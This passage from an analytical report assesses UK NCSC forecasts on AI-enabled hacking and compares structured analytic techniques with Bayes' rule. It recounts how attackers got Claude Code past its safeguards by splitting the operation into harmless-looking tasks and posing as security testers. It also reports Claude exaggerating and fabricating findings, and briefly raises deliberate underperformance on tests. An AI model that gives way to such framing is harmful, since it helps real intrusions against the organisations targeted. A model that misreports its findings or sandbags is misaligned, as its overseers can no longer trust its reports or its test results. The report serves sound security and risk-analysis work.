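| AI fully automates computer hacking | Unlikely | 30% | No | 0.0900 |

The average is about 0.051. Taking the ends of the ranges instead of the midpoints would put it anywhere between 0.034 and 0.072.

Deciding whether the forecasts came true takes some judgement. Better models certainly arrived, but companies rarely publish the size of their models, so readers mostly have to trust that they were "larger". Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes its model Claude doing most of the work of a hacking operation in September 2025, and the company was struck by how quickly such abilities had developed. That makes it hard to argue that progress slowed. People still approved the main steps of the operation, which is good evidence that AI had not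 fully automated hacking by then.

The evidence on open models comes from a year later. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* cites an estimate by the AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government body that tests advanced models, that open models trail the best commercial ones by four to six months. A gap in late 2026 does not prove that open models also trailed in 2025, but it would be odd for them to have taken the lead and lost it again without much notice.

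An average of 0.051 looks excellent beside the 0.25 for always answering 50%. It says very little about the officials' skill, though. All four events went the way they thought likelier, so this is the best score their probabilities could have earned. If the midpoints were exactly right and the events were independent, that would happen about 41% of the time:

0.975 × 0.70 × 0.85 × 0.70 ≈ 0.41

The questions were also easy. Someone who assumed that models would keep improving, companies would stay ahead and hackers would still be needed could have given each outcome a 90% chance and scored 0.01, five times better than the officials.

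The questions were also chosen after the events, and a different choice could have cut the average by a third or doubled it without changing any forecast. The 2023 paper has two more safe judgements, that open models would "almost certainly" improve and that the race to build the best models would "almost certainly" intensify. Adding both as successes lowers the average to 0.034. Officials also saw a "realistic possibility", with a midpoint of 45%, that generative AI would speed up technologies such as quantum computing and new materials. Adding only that judgement raises the average to 0.10 if it came true and 0.08 if it did not.

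Loose wording affects the average even more. If a judge decided that the September 2025 operation was automated enough to count, the average for the original four judgements would jump to 0.15. The officials wrote "by 2025", which could mean the first day of the year or the last. Elsewhere they wrote of the next eighteen months, which would end in spring 2025, before the operation.

### The January 2024 paper and the number of attacks

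The NCSC's main judgement in January 2024 was that AI would "almost certainly" make cyber attacks more numerous and more damaging over the next two years. At first the figures seemed consistent with this. CPO Magazine's *UK NCSC Annual Report* gives 204 "nationally significant" incidents for the year to August 2025, more than double the year before. Eighteen of them were "highly significant". The number of nationally significant incidents fell to 80 the following year, according to Constantin (2026), in *NCSC annual review*. Only the first five months of that year fell within the forecast's two-year period, but a fall of about 60% is a reason to be cautious about treating the earlier rise as confirmation of the forecast.

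Neither number can test the NCSC's causal claim about AI, because that would require knowing how many attacks there would have been without AI. The analysts suggested that more numerous, complex and damaging operations would show that attackers were using AI effectively, but this assumes that AI caused the increase, which is what needs testing. Attacks can also increase because a criminal gang grows or because a popular program has a serious flaw. The same indicator, applied to the later figures, would suggest that attackers were getting less out of AI in 2026, which is hard to believe.

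The NCSC's judgement that the threat to 2025 would come from improvements to existing techniques has held up better. HSToday reported that the NCSC's own 2025 review found attackers using AI in this way, so the main evidence for the forecast comes from the organisation that made it. Sophos (2026) similarly concluded that AI was shortening the time attacks took and that evidence of entirely new types of attack was "limited rather than absent". Sophos sells security products, but it was not assessing its own forecast.

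The NCSC's forecasts about what attackers would need were less accurate. It wrote that only those with money, expertise and good training data would benefit from AI in sophisticated attacks to 2025. It also expected AI to give even the most capable states only "minimal uplift" in *lateral movement*, or getting from one compromised computer to others on the same network. Both forecasts fit poorly with the operation that Anthropic uncovered in September 2025, which was still within the two years they covered.

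### The AI-run espionage campaign

Anthropic attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it called GTG-1002. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of break-ins. Over ten days it banned the accounts it found and notified some of the organisations affected.

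The attackers used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, inside a framework that split each attack into small technical tasks, many of which looked harmless by themselves. The operators also told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences. Once an operator had entered a target, Claude mapped its systems, looked for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them and tested stolen passwords across the network. It then sorted the stolen data by its value as intelligence.

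Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work. The human operators approved the move from scouting to attack, the use of stolen passwords and the final choice of data to take. In one break-in, Claude worked for one to four hours, and a person took two to ten minutes to review its findings and approve the attack. In another example, Claude went through a database for two to six hours, and a person took five to twenty minutes for review.

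The operators had to check Claude's results because it often exaggerated what it had found and sometimes made things up. It reported passwords that did not work and presented public information as a discovery. Anthropic called this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

The group was well resourced, as the NCSC would have expected, but it mostly used open-source software that any security tester could download, and its AI was a commercial product. Anthropic's account gives no indication that the attackers needed special training data of their own. Claude also did much of the lateral movement, the stage where the NCSC had expected AI to help states least. The NCSC had partly allowed for this outcome, citing a "realistic possibility" that data and expertise would matter less as better models spread.

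All of this comes from one company's account of one campaign. Anthropic can see how people use Claude but not what else the attackers were doing, and it based the 80–90% figure on the speed, volume and pattern of requests. It also has mixed interests, since the episode was embarrassing but made its product look powerful. The broad picture is probably right, but the exact percentage is less reliable.

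### "Unlikely to 2027"

In May 2025, four months before Anthropic detected the campaign, the NCSC judged in a paper that the development of "fully automated, end-to-end advanced cyber attacks" was "unlikely to 2027". The next sentence was "Skilled cyber actors will need to remain in the loop." This ruled out attacks that run without people, although "unlikely" means a chance of about 30%. An official who remembered only the second sentence would have been too reassured.

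Skilled people were still involved in the campaign, so it did not refute the judgement, but it showed that little involvement might be enough. The NCSC had expected skilled attackers to experiment with automating parts of an attack. By September, a person could direct hours of the AI's work with a few minutes of attention.

AI models then became much better at attacking networks on their own. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, AISI's simulation of an attack on a small, weakly defended company network. AISI spent five months building a harder test, Zero Energy, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models then compromised this network without human help.

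GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve of its attempts, and GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all eleven of its attempts that ran to the end. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The fastest success took 5 hours 18 minutes. KBY Technologies puts the median cost of a GPT-6.2 Astra success at $168, which a criminal gang could easily afford.

A real attacker would have faced more obstacles. AISI had turned off the models' safeguards against hacking, and the simulated company had no security staff trying to stop them. The network was smaller than most companies' and had no real users. A configuration mistake also gave the models more internal access at the start than AISI had intended. The models may have been very easy to detect, but the test did not measure this.

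The NCSC responded the same day with a post by Peter Haigh, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*. According to KBY Technologies, the agency thought it "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could compromise a proportion of British company networks. That phrase is not on the yardstick, and a "proportion" could be 2% or 60%. The NCSC also warned that cyber risk analyses from 2025 or earlier were probably out of date, which would include its own May 2025 paper. It had already published a successor to that paper in November, *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion*, with projections to 2028.

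### More attacks, but no new kinds

For most of 2026, the number of cyberattacks did not rise in step with AI's abilities. In late September, Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reported that software makers were issuing fixes at a record rate but with no comparable rise in attacks. The NCSC described much the same situation when it launched its annual review on 3 November. Its chief executive, Richard Horne, predicted an unprecedented rise in incidents in the coming months, "not because AI has invented new ways to attack us" but because AI could find old weaknesses on a huge scale (Martin, 2026, *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*).

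Three weeks later the NCSC announced that it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*, attributes the rise to freely available AI hacking frameworks, built for security testing, which attackers were running on cheap open models or on illegally resold access to commercial ones. The best known, Artex, was reportedly used in an attack on the European Commission in October. If the rise began in September, the NCSC took about two months to see it clearly enough to announce it, so anyone who had scored the forecasts on 3 November would have used outdated evidence.

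The weaknesses that attackers exploited were not new, and the NCSC found that the frameworks gave them no capabilities beyond those of a typical attacker. The frameworks were faster, cheaper and more thorough than people, but they were also noisy and so easy to detect. The NCSC warned that later versions might be stealthier. Good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen.

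These findings support several of the NCSC's earlier judgements. In May 2025 its analysts wrote that most attackers would "almost certainly" rely on commercial and open-source models, and they did. The analysts also thought it "highly likely" that the most important development would be the use of AI to find and exploit flaws in software. By November 2026 large technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update, and the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, had fixed more than a thousand in a month. Much of that work was defensive, but it shows that the analysts had focused on the right area.

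### Right, wrong or still open

The judgement about fully automated attacks is harder to mark, because it can mean several things.

| What the judgement could mean | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Skilled people will still do most of the work in advanced attacks | Wrong since the September 2025 campaign |
| Nobody will develop an AI system that can carry out an advanced attack alone | Wrong if AISI's simulated network counts, otherwise open |
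| Skilled people will still have to take part in real advanced attacks | Right so far |
| Fully automated attacks will not use new methods | Right so far |

The NCSC's paper is about the threat from real attackers, so it seems fairest to read its forecast as being about real advanced attacks. The campaign Anthropic reported had human supervisors, and Martin's account of the November findings includes no attack that ran without human involvement. AI models did enter real companies' systems during security tests in the summer of 2026, but mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords, so few people would call those intrusions advanced.

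Counting only new techniques as advanced is too generous to the NCSC, because its forecast could then remain correct even if automated attacks became common. A cheap automated tool that breaks into a hospital through a well-known flaw can do as much damage as a new technique.

The word "development" favours a stricter reading. AISI's test suggests that the main components of an automated attack existed by the end of 2026, even if attackers had not yet used them together against a well-defended target. Whether that amounts to an "advanced" attack depends on how much it matters that the test had no security team defending the network. An unmonitored network is a much easier target, but many real organisations are in roughly that position overnight.

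It is also unclear whether "to 2027" includes 2027 itself. If it doesn't, the judgement about real attacks had less than a month left and would probably hold. If it does, the most dangerous period was still to come, because the NCSC expects open models to reach abilities like those of GPT-6.2 Astra during that year, and anyone who downloads an open model can try to remove its safeguards.

At the 30% midpoint, the forecast will score 0.09 if fully automated attacks do not appear and 0.49 if they do. Their appearance alone would not show that 30% was a bad estimate. But one clear counterexample would disprove the unqualified statement that skilled people will need to stay in the loop. The NCSC called technical surprise "likely" in the same paper, so its analysts had some reason to qualify that statement.

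The NCSC's newer forecasts are somewhat easier to check. Its 2026 annual review rates it "highly likely" (80–90% on the British scale) that attackers will use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on Britain's critical infrastructure by 2028. One well-documented case would settle it, provided that investigators could show the malware was AI-powered and agreed on what that meant. The public may remember a different forecast. ABC News' *UK cyber chief says UK will face AI cyberattacks on critical infrastructure* (2026) presented the attacks as certain in its headline and as "likely" in its summary, which means 55–75% on the same scale.

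Readers also cannot easily tell whether the NCSC has become more worried. RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* reports that in June 2026 the NCSC thought attackers would "likely" use AI by 2028 to exploit known flaws in old technology at scale across critical infrastructure. By November it was using the term "highly likely", but for a single ransomware attack, a forecast that needs much less to come true. If the NCSC had repeated the June question in November, readers could have seen whether its estimate had changed.

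## Structured techniques for testing explanations and assumptions

Officials often need an explanation for something that has already happened, or a judgement on a plan whose results are years away. Brier scores, which grade forecasts once their dates have passed, don't help with either. The NCSC's analysts, for example, needed a way to weigh AI against other explanations for a rise in cyberattacks. Intelligence agencies teach structured analytic techniques for this kind of work.

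### Challenging a judgement before acting on it

In a *key assumptions check*, analysts list everything that must be true for their conclusion to hold, then ask why they believe each item and what could make it false. Suppose a company wants to know whether it can safely publish a model's weights. The case for publishing may assume that nobody can cheaply remove the safeguards, and that no later software will make the same model much more capable. The company can test the first assumption by hiring someone to try to remove the safeguards. No test can settle the second, because it is about the future, so the decision may depend mostly on a guess even if it looked like a technical finding.

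*Devil's advocacy* means asking one person to build the strongest case against the view everyone else holds. If a team agrees that open models will trail the leading commercial ones for another year, the advocate might argue that a thief could publish a leading model's weights tomorrow. Having an official role makes dissent less risky for the advocate, but it also makes the dissent easier to dismiss, because colleagues know that the advocate may not believe the argument.

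In *red-team analysis*, analysts try to reason as a particular opponent would, with that opponent's aims, budget and habits. They might ask how a ransomware gang would use a stolen AI model. A gang that wants quick payment may well ignore the model's most alarming abilities and use it to write better phishing emails. AI developers, however, use "red teaming" to mean attacking a model to see whether it will misbehave. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) lists "red team assessments" among its ways of generating scenarios, a phrase that a former intelligence analyst could easily misread.

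In a *premortem*, a team imagines that its plan has already failed and explains why. For example, before a company relies on one AI system to monitor another, the team imagines that a year has passed and the monitor has missed something disastrous. Each person privately writes down how it happened, and then they compare answers. An engineer with doubts about the monitor can describe them as part of the exercise, without opposing the launch in front of the boss.

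*Warning indicators* help analysts notice slow change. Analysts list in advance what they would expect to see if some development were under way, then check the list at intervals. To find out whether AI is taking over AI research, they might watch for a company whose research output keeps growing through a long hiring freeze. Others have proposed watching public sources for early signs of loss of control. A good indicator is much more likely to appear if the development is real than if it is not. An announcement by an AI company that AI has sped up its research would be a poor indicator, because the company has reason to say so whether or not it is true.

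### How Analysis of Competing Hypotheses works

*Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* (ACH) is one of the best-known structured techniques, and researchers have tested it more directly on analysts than most of the others. Richards Heuer, a CIA analyst, devised it to counter *confirmation bias*, the habit of favouring evidence for an answer one already has in mind. An analyst who suspects sabotage will notice the evidence that fits it, but may overlook that most of that evidence fits an accident just as well.

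Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy*, break the method into eight steps:

1. List all the possible explanations, or hypotheses. Ideally, exactly one of them is true.
2. List the significant evidence.
3. Draw a table with a column for each hypothesis and a row for each item of evidence. Work along each row, rating how consistent the item is with each hypothesis.
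4. Remove any evidence that does not help to tell the hypotheses apart.
5. Add up the inconsistent ratings in each column. The hypothesis with the least evidence against it ranks first.
6. Check whether the ranking would change if a few critical items meant something different.
7. Report the conclusions.
8. Name indicators to watch for in future.

Working along the rows makes the analyst check whether each item of evidence fits some hypotheses better than others. Suppose an AI model fails a test of whether it can help someone make a biological weapon. The model may lack the ability, the testers may have worded the task badly, or the model may be underperforming on purpose. The failure fits all three explanations, so it is no reason to prefer the first. If the model passes after the testers reword the task, that result counts against the first explanation, because a model without the ability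 would have failed again.

The ratings in step 3 run from −2 for "highly inconsistent" to +2 for "highly consistent", but step 5 counts only the negative ones, which can produce odd results. In an example from Mandel and colleagues, hypothesis A has ratings of +2 on four items and −2 on a fifth, while hypothesis B has three zeros, a +1 and a −1. B ranks higher, with a score of −1 against −2, although four of the five items strongly support A.

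They suspect that this rule comes from misapplying the philosopher Karl Popper's ideas. One black swan disproves the claim that all swans are white, while no number of white swans can prove it. But intelligence analysts usually ask about particular events, such as whether a country is building a weapon, and a single conflicting fact rarely rules out an explanation of a particular event.

### The outages of November 2026

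Between 11 and 17 November 2026, computer systems failed at several large American organisations. The first failure, on 11 November, was a worldwide outage of Microsoft's email and workplace tools (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*). *What to know about recent tech outages spurring cyberattack fears* (ABC News, 2026) lists others, with the causes the organisations gave. On 13 November the Federal Aviation Administration grounded all American flights for hours, after work to replace copper wire with fibre-optic cable flooded its network with data. JPMorgan Chase blamed a software bug for trouble on 16 November. On 17 November Apple blamed an internal update, and the National Security Agency (NSA) said that a classified internal network had slowed down during routine maintenance.

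*Trump administration officials size-up a bad stretch for tech* (Matishak, 2026) reports that politicians in both parties feared foreign adversaries were secretly responsible for a series of technology incidents. At a hearing on 18 November, Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, testified that there was no indication of an orchestrated foreign attack. The FBI's deputy director said the bureau's agents had found no malicious activity behind any of the incidents.

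Price and Claman (2026) report in *Jay Clayton addresses concerns amid widespread tech outages* that Clayton had another explanation for some of the outages. He blamed security patches that followed the discovery of a flaw in PHP, a programming language that runs many websites. AI tools were finding flaws in software, and organisations were rushing to fix them before attackers could use them, but a hurried fix can break a working system. Microsoft, however, said its own outage did not stem from AI.

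An analyst could compare three hypotheses about the outages: a coordinated attack, rushed patching of flaws found by AI as the main common cause, and unrelated faults that happened to occur close together. Under the third, patching could still have caused one outage, but not most of them. The numbers in the table illustrate how the methods work and are not estimates of what caused the outages.

| | Coordinated attack | Rushed patching | Unrelated faults |
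|---|---|---|---|
| Probability before the evidence | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.90 |
| Outages cluster in a week | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Investigators find no sign of an attack | 0.2 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| An official blames one outage on patching | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| A company says another did not stem from AI | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.9 |

The first row gives each hypothesis's *prior*, its probability before the analyst looks at the evidence. Unrelated faults start at 90% because most outages have ordinary causes. The other rows give *likelihoods*, how probable each item of evidence would be if the hypothesis were true. If there had been a coordinated attack, investigators would probably have found some trace of it, so the chance of their finding none is only 0.2 in that column.

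Suppose an analyst using ACH treats evidence as inconsistent with a hypothesis when its likelihood under that hypothesis is below one third. The absence of any sign of an attack and the official's statement blaming patching then both count against an attack. The official's statement and the clustering count against unrelated faults. Nothing counts against rushed patching, so it ranks first.

*Bayes' rule*, the standard way to update a probability on new evidence, gives a different answer. Treating the items as independent, the analyst multiplies each hypothesis's prior by its four likelihoods. For patching this is

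0.05 × 0.5 × 0.95 × 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.0076

and dividing by the total for all three hypotheses, 0.0313, gives a probability of about 24%.

| | Coordinated attack | Rushed patching | Unrelated faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inconsistent items (ACH) | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Prior × likelihoods | 0.0006 | 0.0076 | 0.0231 |
| Probability by Bayes' rule | 2% | 24% | 74% |

Unrelated faults are three times as probable as patching. The reversal is due to the prior, which ACH leaves out. The evidence favours patching over unrelated faults by about six to one, but unrelated faults were eighteen times as probable to begin with. In 1,000 batches of outages with these probabilities, patching causes 50, and about 8 of those produce the evidence in the table. Unrelated faults cause 900, and about 23 of those produce the same evidence. An analyst who sees this evidence is therefore more likely to be looking at unrelated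 faults than at patching.

With equal priors, Bayes' rule would also rank patching first, at about 80%. ACH is safe to use when the hypotheses start out about equally likely, but it is misleading when one cause is far more common than the others. This will often be the case for questions about AI, because alarming explanations tend to be new and rare, while mundane ones, such as a bug or a careless employee, are common.

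ACH also captures the strength of evidence poorly. The clustering has a likelihood of 10% under unrelated faults. If the analyst lowered this to 3%, Bayes' rule would make patching and unrelated faults about equally probable, but the ACH count would not change, since both figures are under one third.

The tie between an attack and unrelated faults is more worrying. ACH counts two inconsistent items against each, while Bayes' rule makes unrelated faults 36 times as probable as an attack. If a suspicious senator thinks skilled attackers would escape notice 80% of the time rather than 20%, only one item counts against an attack, so ACH ranks an attack above unrelated faults. Bayes' rule raises the probability of an attack from 2% to about 8%, which seems a more reasonable response to the senator's point.

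The result of Bayes' rule depends on its inputs, and the prior is the easiest to dispute. By November 2026 software makers were issuing fixes at a record rate, so a 5% prior for patching may be too low. If the analyst raised it to 14% and lowered the prior for unrelated faults by the same amount, patching would be about as likely as the explanation now at 74%. Someone who disagrees with the 74% can therefore identify which input they dispute.

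The items are also less independent than the table assumes. *Outage of NSA's classified communications network appears fixed, people familiar say* (DiMolfetta, 2026) also links the NSA's trouble to PHP patches, but it relies on Clayton's word, so the two news stories amount to one piece of evidence. Clayton was also among the officials who said there was no sign of an attack. If he was mistaken or trying to calm the public, two rows of the table are suspect together. Without the row about patching, the probability of unrelated faults rises to 83% and the probability of an attack rises to 7%.

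Officials came to favour the explanation that ACH ranks first. *Consensus mounts that tech outages were fueled by patching of AI-discovered vulnerabilities* (Starks, 2026) reports that federal officials and lawmakers thought a rush to patch had probably contributed. This does not show that ACH was right, because patching can contribute to a week's outages without causing most of them, and the organisations' own accounts include a cable replacement and a software bug. Matishak reports that officials also blamed ageing infrastructure. It would have been best to investigate each outage separately, because choosing among the three hypotheses gives a single explanation for events that may have had several causes.

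The choice of explanation affected what the government did next. Markwayne Mullin, the homeland security secretary, said the administration would ask companies to share more information about big patches before they took effect. That makes sense if patching was the main problem, but it does little about old cables.

### Tests on analysts

ACH's scoring rule is hard to defend in theory, but the method might still help analysts in practice by slowing them down and making them consider alternatives. Mandel and colleagues tested this on 50 British intelligence analysts, who had been in the job for 14 months on average. Half, chosen at random, did their ACH training first and then used the method on a problem. The others worked on the problem however they liked and did the training afterwards.

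The analysts had to work out which of four tribes in a fictional region a detainee belonged to. The tribes made up 5%, 20%, 30% and 45% of the region. The analysts knew how common each of 12 features was in each tribe, such as being under 40 or speaking a certain language, and which features the detainee had. If the features are independent within each tribe, Bayes' rule gives the correct probabilities for the four tribes as 8%, 15%, 46% and 31%.

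| | ACH group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Average error in each probability | 26 points | 21 points |
| Sum of the four probabilities (should be 100%) | 177% | 154% |
| Correlation with the correct ranking | 0.29 | 0.24 |
| Correlation between rated and actual usefulness of evidence | 0.68 | 0.17 |

The control group was a little more accurate, but the gap could easily be due to chance. If ACH made no difference, a gap at least that large would still turn up about one time in seven. The ACH group also did not rank the tribes significantly better, which matters because defenders of ACH could object that the method is meant to rank hypotheses rather than produce exact probabilities.

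Both groups did badly. Random answers would have had an average error of 33 points. An analyst who ignored all the evidence and gave each tribe 25% would have been off by 13.5 points, and one who simply repeated the tribes' shares of the population by 9.5. Much of the analysts' error came from probabilities that added up to far more than 100%. When the researchers rescaled the answers to add up correctly, the average error for all 50 analysts fell from 23 points to 15, and the difference between the groups almost disappeared. (Averaging the rescaled answers reduced the error further, to 9 points, a statistical approach that forecasting researchers have developed much further.)

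ACH did make analysts much better at recognizing which evidence was useful. In the control group, analysts who judged the evidence well also judged the tribes better, but this was not true in the ACH group. Mandel and colleagues tentatively suggest that ACH makes people think hard about each row of the table but then combine the rows with a crude sum. If that is right, analysts could keep the table and use a different method to combine the rows.

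*The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019) examines the written workings of the same 50 analysts, so the two papers report one experiment and do not count as separate failures of ACH. The trained analysts did not follow all of ACH's steps. The evidence on whether ACH reduced confirmation bias was mixed, and it may have increased inconsistency and error. Analysts using ACH were also less likely to use the tribes' population shares, which is the same mistake as leaving out the priors for the outages.

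About 80% of the control group arranged the evidence in a table much like ACH's unprompted. Because most people in both groups did this, the experiment was a poor test of whether laying out the evidence this way helps. It was a better test of the training and the scoring rule, and neither showed any benefit to accuracy.

Real intelligence is messier than the tribe problem, in which every fact was a reliable percentage. In *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, Karvetski and Mandel (2020) gave 227 Canadian graduates vaguer evidence and asked them to judge whether suspects in six graffiti cases were gang members or street artists. In one case, a background check made it "likely" that the suspect was a street artist and an informant of unknown reliability agreed, but a completely reliable informant said the suspect was a gang member. Three of the cases were the other three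 with the two labels swapped, so a consistent person's answers would swap too.

The ACH group did no better on any measure. Its answers to mirrored cases differed by 22 percentage points on average, compared with 18 in the control group, a small difference at the edge of statistical significance. In both groups, the probabilities for the two hypotheses added to more than 100%. Both groups also gave probabilities too close to 50% for the strength of the evidence, given their own definitions of terms such as "likely". People using ACH gave worthless evidence about a third as much weight as perfect evidence, when they should have given it none.

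This experiment described the evidence in vague terms rather than exact percentages, so there were no correct probabilities to score the answers against. It tested whether each person's answers were consistent with one another, which tends to go with accuracy but is not the same thing. The participants were also members of the public with a short introduction to the method. The 2018 and 2020 experiments have different weaknesses, though, and neither found that ACH improved people's final judgements.

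Karvetski and Mandel summarise other tests with similar results. In one, Martha Whitesmith found that ACH reduced neither confirmation bias nor the effect of the order in which people saw evidence. In another, people using ACH treated two perfectly correlated facts as separate evidence, and did so even more when the overlap was easier to see. That would be a serious fault in cases like the outages, where several reports trace back to one official. Mandel is an author of most of the critical experiments, so it matters that Whitesmith, working separately, also found no benefit.

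Mandel and colleagues quote a 2017 review by Stephen Coulthart that found ACH effective, with "a highly credible evidence base", but reject that conclusion because the earlier studies were small and seldom measured accuracy. One of those studies, with 24 participants in four groups, found that ACH reduced confirmation bias in people who were not analysts but had no effect on analysts.

Other reviews have found more experimental support for brainstorming and devil's advocacy than for ACH. Much of this support comes from studies of groups of students and managers that measured how many ideas people produced or how well the group decided. People tend to produce more ideas when they work alone and then pool them than when they talk as a group from the start, which supports the premortem's use of private lists. This evidence supports using these techniques to find possibilities, but it does not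 show that they help anyone estimate the probability of AI catastrophe.

### Transparency as a separate aim

Defenders of structured techniques can reply that accuracy is the wrong test. According to Mandel and colleagues, the US government's manual describes the main function of ACH as getting hypotheses and evidence out of the analyst's head and onto paper. A reviewer can then see which explanations the analyst considered and which evidence led to the conclusion. Before the Iraq war, officials could not tell how much of the agencies' analysis was assumption, which an ACH table might have shown them.

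This is a good argument for writing down hypotheses and evidence, but a weaker one for ACH's way of adding up the evidence. The table of likelihoods for the outages is at least as transparent as an ACH matrix, because it shows everything the matrix does plus the priors and the strength of each item of evidence. The matrix leaves out both, so a reader who sees "0 against 2 and 2" cannot tell that the analyst never asked how common each cause was.

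An ACH matrix can also make disagreement harder to see, because the manuals never define "consistent". One analyst may take it to mean that the evidence is probable if the hypothesis is true, another that the hypothesis is probable given the evidence. Analysts who agree on the meaning can still differ over where "inconsistent" becomes "highly inconsistent". For example, three analysts could agree that five weak items count against hypothesis A and three stronger ones against hypothesis B, yet rank the hypotheses differently. If they all score each weak item −1, A totals −5. B totals −6 for a strict analyst who scores each stronger item −2, and −3 for a lenient one who scores each −1. The third analyst scores two of them −2 and one −1, so B also totals −5 and the hypotheses tie.

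Analysts also do not always use these techniques as described. Artner and colleagues found that some American reports using structured techniques did not make their key assumptions or the logic of the technique clear. The analysts in the British experiment skipped steps. If a matrix does not match how the analyst reached the conclusion, a reviewer who checks the matrix is not checking the reasoning behind the conclusion.

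Some defenders also discount the experiments as too tidy, since working analysts seldom have exact percentages or a complete list of hypotheses. Mandel and colleagues accept this, but see no reason why a method that fails on an easy problem should succeed on a hard one. Their argument is persuasive about judging probabilities but less so about finding hypotheses. The researchers gave both groups the full list of tribes, so they never tested whether ACH helps people think of explanations they would otherwise have missed. For AI, such help may be more valuable than help with judging probabilities, because nobody has a complete list of the ways an advanced system could fail.

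Mandel and Dhami say that intelligence trainers often told them there was "nothing to lose" from structured techniques. The experiments give some reason to doubt that, and the methods take time even when they do no harm. Karvetski and Mandel suggest that analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) may harm the best analysts' work most, by drawing their attention from the problem to the procedure, and may help the weakest analysts, but nobody had tested this.

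### How far AI risk assessors use the techniques

*The Singapore Consensus* (2025) recommends "prospective risk analysis and structured analytical techniques" for harms that have not happened yet, but says these methods are "not yet widely used in AI risk assessment". This is the clearest statement on their uptake. The document sets out research priorities for AI safety and is based on a conference with more than 100 participants from 11 countries. Its contributors were in a good position to know how widely the methods are used, because they included staff from several leading AI companies and government institutes.

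*The Singapore Consensus* uses the phrase more broadly than intelligence agencies do. Its examples include scenario analysis, threat modelling, *bow-tie analysis* (a diagram with the causes of an accident on one side and its consequences on the other) and the Delphi method, in which experts give estimates, see one another's answers and revise. It does not name ACH. Engineers are the main users of several of these methods, and the document mentions nuclear safety and aircraft control as fields that rely on such techniques. The statement is therefore good evidence that AI assessors seldom use structured methods of any kind, but it provides little evidence about intelligence techniques in particular.

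Other work on AI risk has also borrowed heavily from engineers. *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (2023) reviewed techniques from other safety-critical industries that could be used by companies trying to build *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), roughly AI that can do most mental work as well as people. They included the *fault tree*, which works backwards from an accident to its possible causes, and the *event tree*, which works forwards from a first failure to its possible results. The review warned that both may be too simple for catastrophic risks from AI, which involve complex interactions between events that do not simply happen or fail to happen. ACH has a similar limitation, since its hypotheses are supposed to exclude one another.

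Two years later, *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* nevertheless includes fault trees, event trees, expert elicitation and root cause analysis among its suggested techniques. Their inclusion is not evidence that AI companies use them or that they produce good results.

The difficulty remained in September 2026. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), which came out of a workshop on the subject, found that existing analyses of catastrophic AI risk are hard to use directly for decisions such as which safeguards to fund first or where to set a limit on acceptable risk. Experts dispute both the probabilities and which events could lead to which others.

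Techniques that bring out assumptions and alternatives should be most useful for disputes about scenarios. A company could run a key assumptions check on a *safety case*, the structured argument that its system is safe to use, and this would take only a few people's time. *The Singapore Consensus* already calls for structured assessments for safety cases. The company would then have to estimate how likely each assumption was to be false, and ACH would not help with that. Stebbins and colleagues propose adding forecasting methods to techniques such as scenario planning and red-team analysis, so that analysts also estimate how likely the possibilities they identify are.

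## Modelling the adversary, human or AI

Before analysts can do a red-team analysis, they need an *adversary model*, which describes an opponent's aims, capabilities, resources and likely methods. They commonly build one by asking whether the opponent wants to do the harm (intent), has the skill and money for it (capability), and can reach the target (opportunity).

A theft requires intent, skill and access, so analysts often treat a threat as the product of the three, which is zero if any one of them is zero. For example, a rival government may have the intent and the hackers to steal a company's model weights, but no way to reach the machines that hold them. An engineer at the company can reach those machines every day but probably has no wish to steal the weights. A teenage hobbyist may want the weights badly but have neither the skill nor the access.

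Intent is usually the hardest of the three to judge. The company can inspect its own defences and get some idea of attackers' skill from their past operations, but it can't observe intent directly, and intent can change quickly. Cautious analysts may therefore plan for whatever an opponent is able to do, though they then risk assuming that everyone who could attack will do so.

*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos et al., 2025) describes threat modelling as a branch of risk modelling that usually assumes an adversary who specifically intends harm. That assumption suits spies and criminals, but it is a doubtful starting point for an AI system that does damage while trying to finish its work.

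### RAND's five classes of attacker

Much of the later work on AI security takes its adversary model from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 RAND report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues. Jeff Alstott, the former IARPA programme manager, co-wrote the report, and Jason Matheny co-wrote an interim version in 2023. The report sorts attacks into five classes of "operational capacity" (OC) and matches each to a security level (SL) that should stop it.

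| Class | Kind of operation | Matching security level |
|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateur attempts, such as those of hobbyist hackers | SL1 |
| OC2 | Opportunistic attacks by individual professionals | SL2 |
| OC3 | Attacks by criminal gangs, with about ten people and $1 million | SL3 |
| OC4 | Routine operations by leading state hacking agencies | SL4 |
| OC5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | SL5 |

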